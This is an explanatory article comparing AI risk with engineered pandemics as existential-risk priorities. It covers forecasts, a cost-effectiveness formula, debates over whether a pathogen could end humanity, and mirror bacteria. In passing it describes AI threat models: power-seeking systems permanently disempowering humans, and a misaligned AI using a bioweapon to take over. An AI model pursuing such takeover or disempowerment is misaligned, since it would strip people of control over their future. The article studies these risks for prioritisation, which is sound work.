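# AI risk and engineered pandemics as competing existential-risk priorities

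## The two risks and the choice between them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pandemics could each cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people or an AI system designed or modified. The danger from AI is mainly that systems much more capable than today's could take control from humans, though people could also use such systems to do irreversible harm. The fields that work on these dangers are AI safety and biosecurity. Many people who study existential risk consider these the two greatest dangers, according to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some donors fund both fields, and some people could work in either, so someone has to decide where additional money and people should go.

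Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and about 1–3% from biology, but still recommended that a number of people in AI safety and policy move to biosecurity. At the time, Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of both fields that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. She posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out where money and careers do the most good.

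Her advice was for generalists, people whose strengths are operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. She argued that biology is currently much more neglected than AI and has plenty of straightforward work that could remove a large part of the problem, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. She thought such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. She expected moving to biology to suit engineers, physical scientists and people who find it hard to tell whether their work on AI does any good. She said that biology was not her field and that she was partly deferring to others on the size of the risk. Julian Hazell, in *JulianHazell's Quick takes*, seconded the advice but said he had not thought about it much either, so his support adds little independent evidence.

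Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, replied by asking whether the 1–3% figure included AI-assisted biological catastrophes and allowed for the possibility that superintelligence arrives soon. Cotra answered that the figure came largely from her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity. She guessed that it included people using language models or biological design tools to make worse weapons, whether released deliberately or accidentally. It left out a misaligned AI using a bioweapon to try to take over. Defences against pathogens would help in that case too, so she conceded that her comparison was tilted somewhat towards AI, though not by a giant amount, because bioweapons are only one route to takeover. She said the figure did allow for superintelligence arriving soon.

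Lifland also objected that percentages of existential risk leave out other reasons to work on AI, such as making a good future better or preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Cotra agreed that anyone moved by those reasons and suited to the work has a stronger case for staying. But she thought most generalists in the field work on takeover and ordinary misuse, where the comparison with biology is fair.

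The philosopher David Thorstad saw little evidence for existential risk from biology, and complained that people rarely told him exactly what they feared. Snyder-Beattie gave mirror life as a concrete example. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise, and he would count them as an existential risk to an unprepared world.

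### Extinction, existential catastrophe and mass death

The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a global collapse without recovery, and a world in which people live on indefinitely but have permanently lost control of their future. It does not include a plague that kills billions if the survivors rebuild.

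Writers often use "extinction risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* distinguishes the two, then treats them as interchangeable for its own purposes. Mass death has no agreed threshold. *Climate Endgame*, a paper on extreme warming, uses losses of 10% and 25% of the world's population as markers and describes them as partly arbitrary. The 10% marker represents a loss with a historical precedent. 80,000 Hours estimates that the Black Death killed about that share of humanity.

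Mixing the categories can mislead badly because estimates for different events can have the same percentages. A forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours cites produced median estimates of about 1–3% for a biological event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 for extinction from the same cause. Cotra's 1–3% is for existential catastrophe, which is far worse than the first event and a somewhat broader category than extinction.

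The most common fear about AI is loss of control. In a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith analysed a catastrophe in which AI systems permanently disempower nearly all humans without anyone intending it. This could happen without any deaths, and Carlsmith allowed that one can question whether it would count as existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four endpoints: a disaster from which people recover, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction. On this account, disempowerment can happen gradually and without an initial acute disaster, so a death toll is a poor measure of how bad an outcome is.

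The comparison therefore depends on which outcomes are counted. Someone who counts only extinction must exclude AI takeovers that leave people alive and pandemics that leave a few scattered survivors. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today will also count pandemics that kill hundreds of millions but go no further, which makes biological risk look more urgent.

The definition of existential catastrophe is open to argument. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys definitions that differ in whether they judge by actual outcomes or by prospects at the time, and in whether they measure the loss in expected value or in potential. If a pandemic left isolated groups with a one-in-ten chance of ever rebuilding, it would already be an existential catastrophe judged by prospects, but judged by outcome, nobody could say until the groups recovered or failed. Carlsmith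 points out that if the loss is measured in expected value, merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as a catastrophe.

### What each field includes

AI safety covers technical research, governance and field-building (recruiting and training people) to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. The meaning of "biosecurity" varies more. Laboratory scientists contrast it with biosafety. *Advances in Synthetic Biology and Biosafety Governance* assigns unintentional hazards to biosafety and theft or deliberate misuse to biosecurity. People who compare biological risks with AI risks usually use "biosecurity" to mean work aimed at the worst biological catastrophes, whether they result from a laboratory leak or an attack.

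Specialists call those worst cases global catastrophic biological risks. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defines them as biological events of tremendous scale that could severely damage civilisation and might jeopardise its long-term survival. *For the Good of the Globe* adopts an older definition, which describes sudden, extraordinary disasters that governments and companies could not control even collectively. It covers natural pandemics and extreme drug resistance as well as engineered pathogens. Neither definition requires permanent damage, so both include far more than existential risks.

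Pandemic preparedness is the public-health effort against outbreaks of any origin. It is much larger than biosecurity and mostly targets natural disease. The two overlap because a surveillance system or a broad-spectrum vaccine can help against both natural and engineered outbreaks. But according to 80,000 Hours, few people in the wider field work specifically on engineered or civilisation-threatening pandemics.

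### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Cotra's advice makes sense once one separates the size of a problem from the good that one more worker can do. The usual tool for this is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky devised it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* states that form as three ratios:

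- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares problems by how much better the world would be if each were solved, what fraction of it a doubling of effort would solve, and how much effort it already gets. These three factors are defined so that the middle terms cancel when they are multiplied, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. A very large problem can still score badly. Ageing, for example, causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it very hard to solve, which counts heavily against working on it now.

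Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* compares a problem that receives $1 billion a year with one that receives $10 billion. If doubling the funding produces the same proportional progress on each problem, that progress costs ten times as much on the second.

### The value of the next dollar

For a catastrophe, the framework reduces to a short formula. Let R be the probability of the catastrophe, S the current spending on preventing it, and k the share of R that a doubling of S would remove. If every doubling does the same amount of good, an extra sum x removes

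R · k · log₂(1 + x/S).

Setting x equal to S gives R·k, the effect of one full doubling. When x is small beside S, the logarithm is close to x/(S·ln 2), so the next dollar removes about

**R · k / (S · ln 2).**

R stands for importance, k for tractability and 1/S for neglectedness. Because the best projects come first, the next dollar does about 1.44 times (1/ln 2) as much as the average dollar in the doubling. This figure is approximate partly because k can mean a share of today's risk or, as 80,000 Hours uses it, a share of the risk remaining at each step. At k = 10%, the two readings differ by about 5%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in R.

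In a hypothetical example, one risk has a 20% chance of happening, the world spends $1 billion a year on it, and doubling that spending would remove 5% of the risk. A second risk has a 2% chance of happening and gets $100 million a year, and doubling its spending would also remove 5% of the risk. An extra $1 million would lower either risk by about 0.0014 percentage points, because the second is a tenth as likely but also gets a tenth of the money. If doubling the spending on the second risk would instead remove 10% of it, the extra $1 million would lower it by twice as much as it would lower the first.

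Cotra's ranges put AI risk at 7 to 30 times biological risk. To be an equal priority, biosecurity has to make up that difference through k/S, by being more tractable, less crowded or both. The formula shows that this is possible, but not whether it is true of actual budgets.

The formula also depends on how returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt argues that fields made up of many different problems tend towards logarithmic returns. His evidence includes the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which grew roughly linearly while spending on them grew exponentially. He calls the pattern a first approximation and says it fails at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near the end, where they may be lower. He also cites research that found logarithmic returns in mature sciences but a square-root pattern in young ones. AI risk and engineered pandemics are both young fields,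 so their returns may follow the square-root pattern. The value of an extra dollar would then fall more slowly as funding grows, and the smaller field would have less of an advantage than the formula implies.

Open Philanthropy thought of returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a flatter curve. The choice of curve matters because ten times as much money lowers the value of the next dollar by a factor of about 2.4 on the flatter curve and by a factor of ten on the logarithmic one. Very small fields may even have increasing returns for a while, and 80,000 Hours thinks this is possible when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue.

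The spending to count in S also depends on how long the results last. Mosquito nets wear out in two years, so S is roughly what people spend on them in that period. For a vaccine, which only needs to be invented once, 80,000 Hours would count all the research money ever spent. Biosecurity includes both kinds of work, such as stockpiling equipment that expires and developing detection methods that don't.

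The easiest mistake is to let R and S describe different problems. In *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (back-of-the-envelope calculations), Lizka Vaintrob warns against dividing the importance of a broad problem by the budget of a narrow one. For biology, that would mean counting every route to a biological catastrophe in R but including in S only projects explicitly aimed at catastrophic risk, even though general health spending also reduces some of that risk. A similar mistake is possible with k. Vaintrob doubts that any amount of technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero, so an estimate for that research should cover only the part of the risk it can reduce.

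Two sources disagree about whether biosecurity or AI safety is more neglected, probably because they draw the boundaries of biosecurity differently. Cotra says biology is much more neglected. 80,000 Hours says AI safety is, because public health and biosecurity are larger and longer established, and it ranks catastrophic pandemics as somewhat less pressing than AI, though probably not massively so. 80,000 Hours seems to count the whole biosecurity profession, and Cotra only the few groups building defences against the worst pathogens. For a generalist who might join one of those groups, Cotra's boundary looks more useful, provided that the estimate of R covers only what such groups can affect and that S includes other people's work towards the same goal.

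Her advice was also about people "on the current margin". If the formula is applied to headcount instead of dollars, doubling the biosecurity workforce halves the value of the next recruit. So she could urge a number of generalists to switch to biosecurity while still thinking AI was the much larger problem, and the case for each further switch would weaken as more people moved.

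## Estimates of the probability of each catastrophe

Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency to work from, and every figure for these two risks is a judgement, even where a model produced it. The best-known pair is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Aird (2020) collected these and many other estimates in a database, including the medians from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and the far lower figures from James Fodor's critical review of Ord's book.

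The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group about both risks in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were domain experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They separately estimated the probability of extinction, which the Institute defined as a population below 5,000, and of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In 2025, Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival is something like 1–3%, the range that Cotra borrowed.

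| Estimate | Outcome and horizon | AI | Biology | AI-to-biology ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 2.5 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| Fodor, 2020 | Existential catastrophe (AI) or extinction (biology) within 100 years | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 250 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
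| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025 | Threat to human survival, in our lifetimes | 30% (supposed) | 1–3% | 10–30 |
| Cotra, 2025 | Existential catastrophe | 20–30% | 1–3% | 7–30 |

The biology column covers engineered pathogens only, except in the last two rows, where it covers biological catastrophes generally. The tournament figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute, and from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

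The 30% for AI in Snyder-Beattie's row is hypothetical. He was explaining why he works on biology, and said that if someone puts extinction from AI at 30%, differences in tractability and neglectedness could still outweigh the gap between the two risks. He had just said he didn't think biology was more than an order of magnitude less important than AI, which fits the top of his range for biology better than the bottom. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, has a wider gap, with 50% for AI and 1% for an engineered pandemic, though its author calls those numbers poorly thought out.

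### How people arrived at the figures

Ord's numbers are personal estimates. He says they should indicate the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times higher or lower. If the two estimates can vary that much independently, AI could be anywhere from a third as dangerous as engineered pandemics to 27 times as dangerous. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject. Aird also could not tell what Ord's figure for "unaligned AI" covers. Ord writes mostly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI systems. If his 1 in 10 estimate excludes those, his 3-to-1 ratio of AI risk to engineered-pandemic risk is too low for AI as a whole.

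The 2008 survey produced nearly the same ratio, but this is weak confirmation because, as Aird warns, many estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked to each other at length. Fodor said nobody should take his figures very seriously and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. His AI figure is 250 times his biology figure partly because the first covers one pathway to existential catastrophe and the second covers extinction alone. Hadshar lists Fodor's AI estimate as 0.0005%, which looks like Aird's 0.05% written as a fraction. Using 0.0005% would cut the ratio from 250 to 2.5.

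The tournament's 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts) spent June to October 2022 making forecasts alone, then discussing and revising them in teams. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for the long-range questions the Institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method it called reciprocal scoring.

The Institute worried that written arguments about extinction or mass death from pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so it asked only for numerical estimates on these questions, in surveys before and after the tournament. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven answered the second, which supplied the figures in the table. Williams cautions that these biorisk experts do not represent their field, partly because the Institute recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk. The experts'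 ratio of 3 compares the median estimate of 29 AI specialists on AI with that of these seven people on biology, so it may not match what any single expert believed.

The superforecasters' ratio of 38 also depends heavily on which survey answers are used. Their median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold between the two surveys, and the earlier median would give a ratio of about 4 with the same AI figure. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered the final survey had a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI, which would lower the ratio to about 22.

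On biology, superforecasters and biorisk experts disagree mostly about the worst outcomes. Their median probabilities were 4% and 10.25% for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, 0.8% and 3% for one killing a tenth, and 0.01% and 1% for extinction. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about 1 in 80 of the catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity to end in extinction, while the experts expected 1 in 3. The same division for AI gives about 1 in 6 and 1 in 4. Whether AI is 3 or 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction therefore depends on how often a catastrophic pandemic would lead to extinction, and the survey collected no arguments about that.

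The experts' answers may also be inconsistent. Their median forecast was zero bioweapon attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050, fewer than the superforecasters expected, yet they put the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 a hundred times higher. The different end dates could explain some of this. Williams suggests that one or both groups did not connect their overall estimates to the specific routes to extinction, or that the experts were considering routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

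Snyder-Beattie did not explain how he derived his 1–3%, but he did estimate one component, the probability of extinction from mirror bacteria. He once put it at 1–2%, and thinks it may have fallen to 0.25% after most of the relevant scientists turned against building them. If 1–3% is his current total, other biological dangers must make up most of it.

### A model of biological attacks

One well-known estimate of AI risk, in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises. The first four, at 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, give about a 14% chance that AI systems seek power in harmful ways by 2070, and the remaining premises reduce this to a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The closest equivalent for biological risk is *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which uses several rough methods, including extrapolation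 from past terrorism and war.

It assumes that deaths follow a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than N people is N^(−a). For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons they took a = 0.5 from earlier research. Each tenfold rise in deaths then makes an attack about three times rarer. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is

(5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014.

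"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" (2017) estimates the annual risk of extinction from bioterrorism at 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate uses a power law to extrapolate from the death tolls of past attacks. It assumes that there is one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks killing more than 5 billion people would eventually lead to extinction.

For war the exponent is 0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion. They assumed a new war every two years, a one-in-ten chance that bioweapons would be responsible for so many deaths, and again a one-in-ten chance of extinction:

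0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

The two parts add up to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year, the figure Aird records. Over a century that is about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, which is close to the superforecasters' 0.01% and about 175 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Raising or lowering the exponent by 0.1 changes the chance of a 5-billion-death event about ninefold. The 10% chance of extinction is a guess, and using 1% or 100% instead would lower or raise the result tenfold. Varying the terrorism exponent from 0.4 to 0.6 and the chance of extinction from 1% to 100% spreads the terrorism estimate over nearly four orders of magnitude. Williams also notes that there is no suspected case of a bioweapon killing even 100,000 people, while the model extrapolates to an event that kills 50,000 times as many.

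Aird's database lists another of the paper's estimates, for global pandemics, as 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, a 5,000-fold range. Aird was unsure whether this estimate includes accidental releases of engineered pathogens.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that reducing extinction risk can be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks, even on conservative estimates. They did not need precise probabilities because they gave great weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, so even a very small probability could justify spending. Their argument is much less useful for comparing engineered pandemics with AI, because the same future generations are at stake in both cases and the comparison therefore depends on the probabilities.

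Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% is 50 to 160 times the paper's figure for attacks and war. The later range covers all biological threats and reflects eight more years of thinking, including about mirror bacteria, so the two estimates do not directly contradict each other. However, the published model does not support the later estimate.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Ord does not support his 1 in 30 estimate. In the previous part of the series, Thorstad says that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and that even these lower estimates have little credible support.

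Thorstad responds to each part of Ord's case. Ord lists escapes from laboratories and concludes that even the highest level of containment is inadequate for pathogens that could cause a pandemic at least as bad as the 1918 flu. Thorstad accepts that the escapes happened but argues that a repeat of 1918 would not be an existential catastrophe. The worst case modelled in a thousand-page report on risky pathogen research, which the US government commissioned in 2014, was 80 million deaths. Ord describes the size of the Soviet bioweapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and tons of smallpox, but according to Thorstad he leaves out how far it was from producing a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord also suggests that states might build a pathogen that threatens everyone as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim, so Ord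 needs to defend the claim in more than a sentence.

Ord's last argument is that biotechnology is spreading to more people, and that some groups would want to use it for mass killing. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made nerve gas and tried to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad disputes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. His more important objection is that, even if some groups have the motive, Ord had to show that they could soon acquire the means to cause an existential catastrophe, and Ord mostly asks questions about that.

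Thorstad cites studies that find little danger in do-it-yourself biology today. One commenter replies that the past is a poor guide to a risk that grows with technology. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and no one could have empirical evidence of that yet. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 1 in 30.

Another reply is that Ord's estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, so a sceptic who shows that a pathogen could not kill everyone has not refuted it. This explains some of the gap between Ord's estimate and those of people who estimate extinction, such as Fodor and the tournament participants, but probably not most of it. Ord takes the Black Death, which killed 25 to 50 percent of people in the regions it struck, as evidence that civilisation would survive similar losses worldwide. On that view, a pandemic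 would have to be much worse than the Black Death before permanent collapse became likely.

Thorstad also appeals to an expert consensus against high estimates, but his evidence for it is weaker than he suggests, because he cites particular studies and panels and no survey of the field. The tournament's biorisk experts gave a median of 1% for extinction alone, within a factor of about three of Ord's estimate. But there were only seven of them, and about 42% of all the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, so this median doesn't establish what most specialists think either.

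Thorstad shows that Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics has no derivation. That is a reason to treat it as uncertain, but it is not evidence for any particular lower number. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is also a personal one, so the same doubt applies equally to it.

### What the ratios can bear

People who doubt one of the two risks tend to doubt the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biology and nuclear war. Thorstad is an example from outside the tournament, since the same series also criticizes Carlsmith's report on AI. Dividing each person's estimate for one risk by their estimate for the other cancels differences that come from general pessimism. Among the table's estimates for extinction and existential catastrophe,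 the highest AI figure is 600 times the lowest and the highest biology figure is about 16,000 times the lowest, but the highest ratio is only 100 times the lowest, or about 15 times without Fodor.

The ratio of AI risk to biological risk is steadier than either probability, but only when both estimates come from the same person or group. Comparing the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI with Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% for biology would make biology look like the greater danger. Comparing Cotra's 30% for AI with the superforecasters' 0.01% for biology would make an AI catastrophe look 3,000 times as likely as a biological one, but both results mostly reflect differences in temperament between the forecasters.

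Scepticism about existential risk lowers estimates for both catastrophes, but it lowers them more for engineered pandemics than for AI. Superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction were 8 times lower than the experts' for AI and 100 times lower for engineered pathogens. Scepticism therefore favours biosecurity over AI safety only if it is about AI in particular, rather than existential risk in general.

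Track records do not show whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between accuracy on such questions and beliefs about existential risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that waiting will not help much, because surviving to 2100 would barely distinguish a 3% forecast from a 0.4% one. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

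Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees thought tournament participants were less prone to this, since they were more used to probabilities or had already formed views. But even a much weaker effect could meaningfully change a figure like 0.01%, and therefore the ratio of 38.

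The tournament's AI figures are also old, since participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In the final survey, the Institute asked them to suppose that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Anyone who now expects such systems well before 2070 should probably start from the higher figures. The ratio would not necessarily rise, because such systems could also make biological attacks more likely.

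In the formula for the next dollar, Ord's ratio of 3 means that a dollar spent on biosecurity must remove three times as large a share of its risk as a dollar spent on AI safety to be equally valuable. With the superforecasters' ratio of 38, it must remove 38 times as large a share. Tournament participants made a version of this judgement when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of the money and researchers, even though superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

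## Whether an engineered pandemic could end humanity

On biology, the tournament's forecasters disagreed most about extinction. In his critical review of *The Precipice*, James Fodor argues that a pathogen could cause extinction only if five conditions all held:

1. Biology allows a pathogen that could kill everyone.
2. People develop the technology to engineer it.
3. Someone with both the desire and the ability makes it and releases it.
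4. Governments fail to contain it.
5. Medicine fails to produce a vaccine or treatment in time.

Fodor begins his case against the first condition with death rates. The deadliest disease that spreads readily between people, a form of Ebola, kills about 90% of those it infects. If a disease that lethal infected everyone, about 800 million people would survive, and a death rate of 99.9% would still leave 8 million. Fodor takes 7,000 as the smallest population that could recover, so extinction would require more than 99.9999% of people to die. He also doubts that one organism could be extremely lethal, spread unnoticed and thrive in every climate, because changing one trait of a pathogen tends to change others. Ord cites an experiment in which a bird flu with a high death rate in humans became able to spread through the air between ferrets. Fodor points out that none of the ferrets that caught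 it this way died.

On the third condition, he argues that a developer could not be confident in such a pathogen without extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. On the fourth, one country that kept the disease out would prevent extinction. On the fifth, far more researchers work on preventing disease than on causing it, so he expects any technology that could produce such a pathogen to produce countermeasures too.

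The probability of extinction is the product of the five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The product matches Fodor's estimate of 0.0002% if each probability is about 7%, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 if each is about 50%. However, Ord's estimate also covers permanent collapse, which does not require all five conditions.

The last two conditions depend heavily on the first three. Someone able to design a pathogen for lethality might also design it to defeat quarantines and vaccines, so the success of public health against ordinary diseases may be a poor guide. The defender may also have to spend much more than the attacker. In an example Snyder-Beattie gave 80,000 Hours, enough vaccine for one country cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making the virus. Better biotechnology helps both sides, as Fodor argues, but it may not help defenders in time.

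### What past pandemics can show

Thorstad offers a dozen reasons for doubt in parts 9 to 11 of his series, several of them historical. The fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. During COVID-19, simple public-health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020, and a new vaccine ended an ongoing pandemic for the first time. He also cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any bioterrorist to use an imperfect strain and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest. Practitioners with decades of laboratory experience similarly told Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, that bioweapons are difficult to make.

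Disease has more often contributed to extinctions than caused them alone. *Extinction of the human species* reports that disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. According to the review, a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction but could plausibly contribute alongside other factors.

This history is good evidence about natural pandemics, and Ord uses it himself. He argues that humans and similar species have lasted too long for the natural extinction risk to exceed 0.1% a century, and he puts existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. Thorstad thinks even that estimate needs more support, since nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to produce an existential catastrophe. A commenter replies that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some much deadlier.

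The history of natural disease is weaker evidence about engineered pandemics. Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce, and one that kills its hosts too quickly may not reach new ones, but a person designing a weapon has other aims. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours, "We can do worse than nature," and noted that engineers already make materials stronger than any natural ones. His analogy is a good reason not to treat the worst natural disease as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how far beyond that limit anyone could get, and the gap between killing 90% of people and killing 99.9999% is very large.

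### Bunkers, islands and the people left alive

To end humanity, even a pathogen that killed everyone it infected would have to reach everyone. In his research on disaster refuges, Nick Beckstead points to people it might not reach, including those in government bunkers and private shelters, submarine crews, and 100 to 200 uncontacted peoples. A few thousand survivors could perhaps rebuild over many generations. Boyd and Wilson study islands as deliberate refuges in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021).

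Isolation fails if people take the infection in with them. Snyder-Beattie's example is HIV, which usually takes eight to ten years to cause lethal symptoms and circulated for more than 50 years before doctors discovered it. A disease with a similar delay that spread through the air could reach most bunkers and submarines before anyone thought of sealing them. The delay also weakens the common argument that very lethal diseases kill people too quickly to spread widely, because infected people would pass the disease on long before they died. Uncontacted peoples would still have some protection, since they were isolated from the start.

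Isolation also fails if the pathogen is still in the environment when people leave their shelters. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that fungal infections that persist in the environment have driven several frog species extinct. A shelter with a year of food protects its occupants from a pandemic that ends within the year, but not from a pathogen that stays in the soil and air permanently.

A pandemic could also do lasting damage without infecting everyone. *No Place to Hide*, a study of how well different regions would withstand global catastrophes, describes how the loss of health care, essential workers and supply chains could kill far more people than the disease, partly through famine. Fodor thinks famine is unlikely because a higher death toll leaves more stored food for each survivor. But stored food helps only while it lasts and people can reach it. Once it runs out, survivors need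 working farms and transport.

But an existential catastrophe would also require that civilisation never recover. Ord and Fodor both point to Europe's recovery from the Black Death, and Fodor adds that population losses of up to 90% did not end civilisation in sixteenth-century Mesoamerica. These are the best precedents available, but in both cases other parts of the world kept functioning. Snyder-Beattie compares restarting civilisation to restarting a bicycle, which is hard without momentum. Nobody has observed a worldwide collapse, so neither side has direct evidence about recovery from one.

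An attacker who expected some people to survive could also prepare a shelter and then hunt down the survivors by ordinary means. The argument that isolated groups would survive is therefore strongest when the release is accidental or the attacker has no plan beyond it.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the leading candidate for a pathogen that could cause extinction directly, mainly because they might persist in the environment and infect many species. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life uses left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so such a bacterium might evade them. Mirror viruses are much less worrying, according to *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, partly because they could not use our cells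 to reproduce.

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) warned against creating mirror organisms. Two of its 38 authors later described the warning in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*. The 38 included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and some had spent years working towards the technology. They thought scientists could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years.

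Adamala and colleagues argued that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and would probably also escape the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The group did not predict extinction, but said it could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. It added that even a bacterium with a narrower range could do irreversible harm. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, went further, saying that infections "would spread without check," in a remark repeated in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024).

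Snyder-Beattie thinks life with mirror bacteria would be more like living without an immune system than like a pandemic. He told 80,000 Hours that the bacteria would probably not take over the soil, but that there might be traces of them almost everywhere. Antibiotics would not be enough, because even if the United States devoted all its antibiotic production to the problem, including drugs for farm animals, it could cover perhaps 10% of its population. Those people would need the drugs every day for life, and any interruption in production could be fatal.

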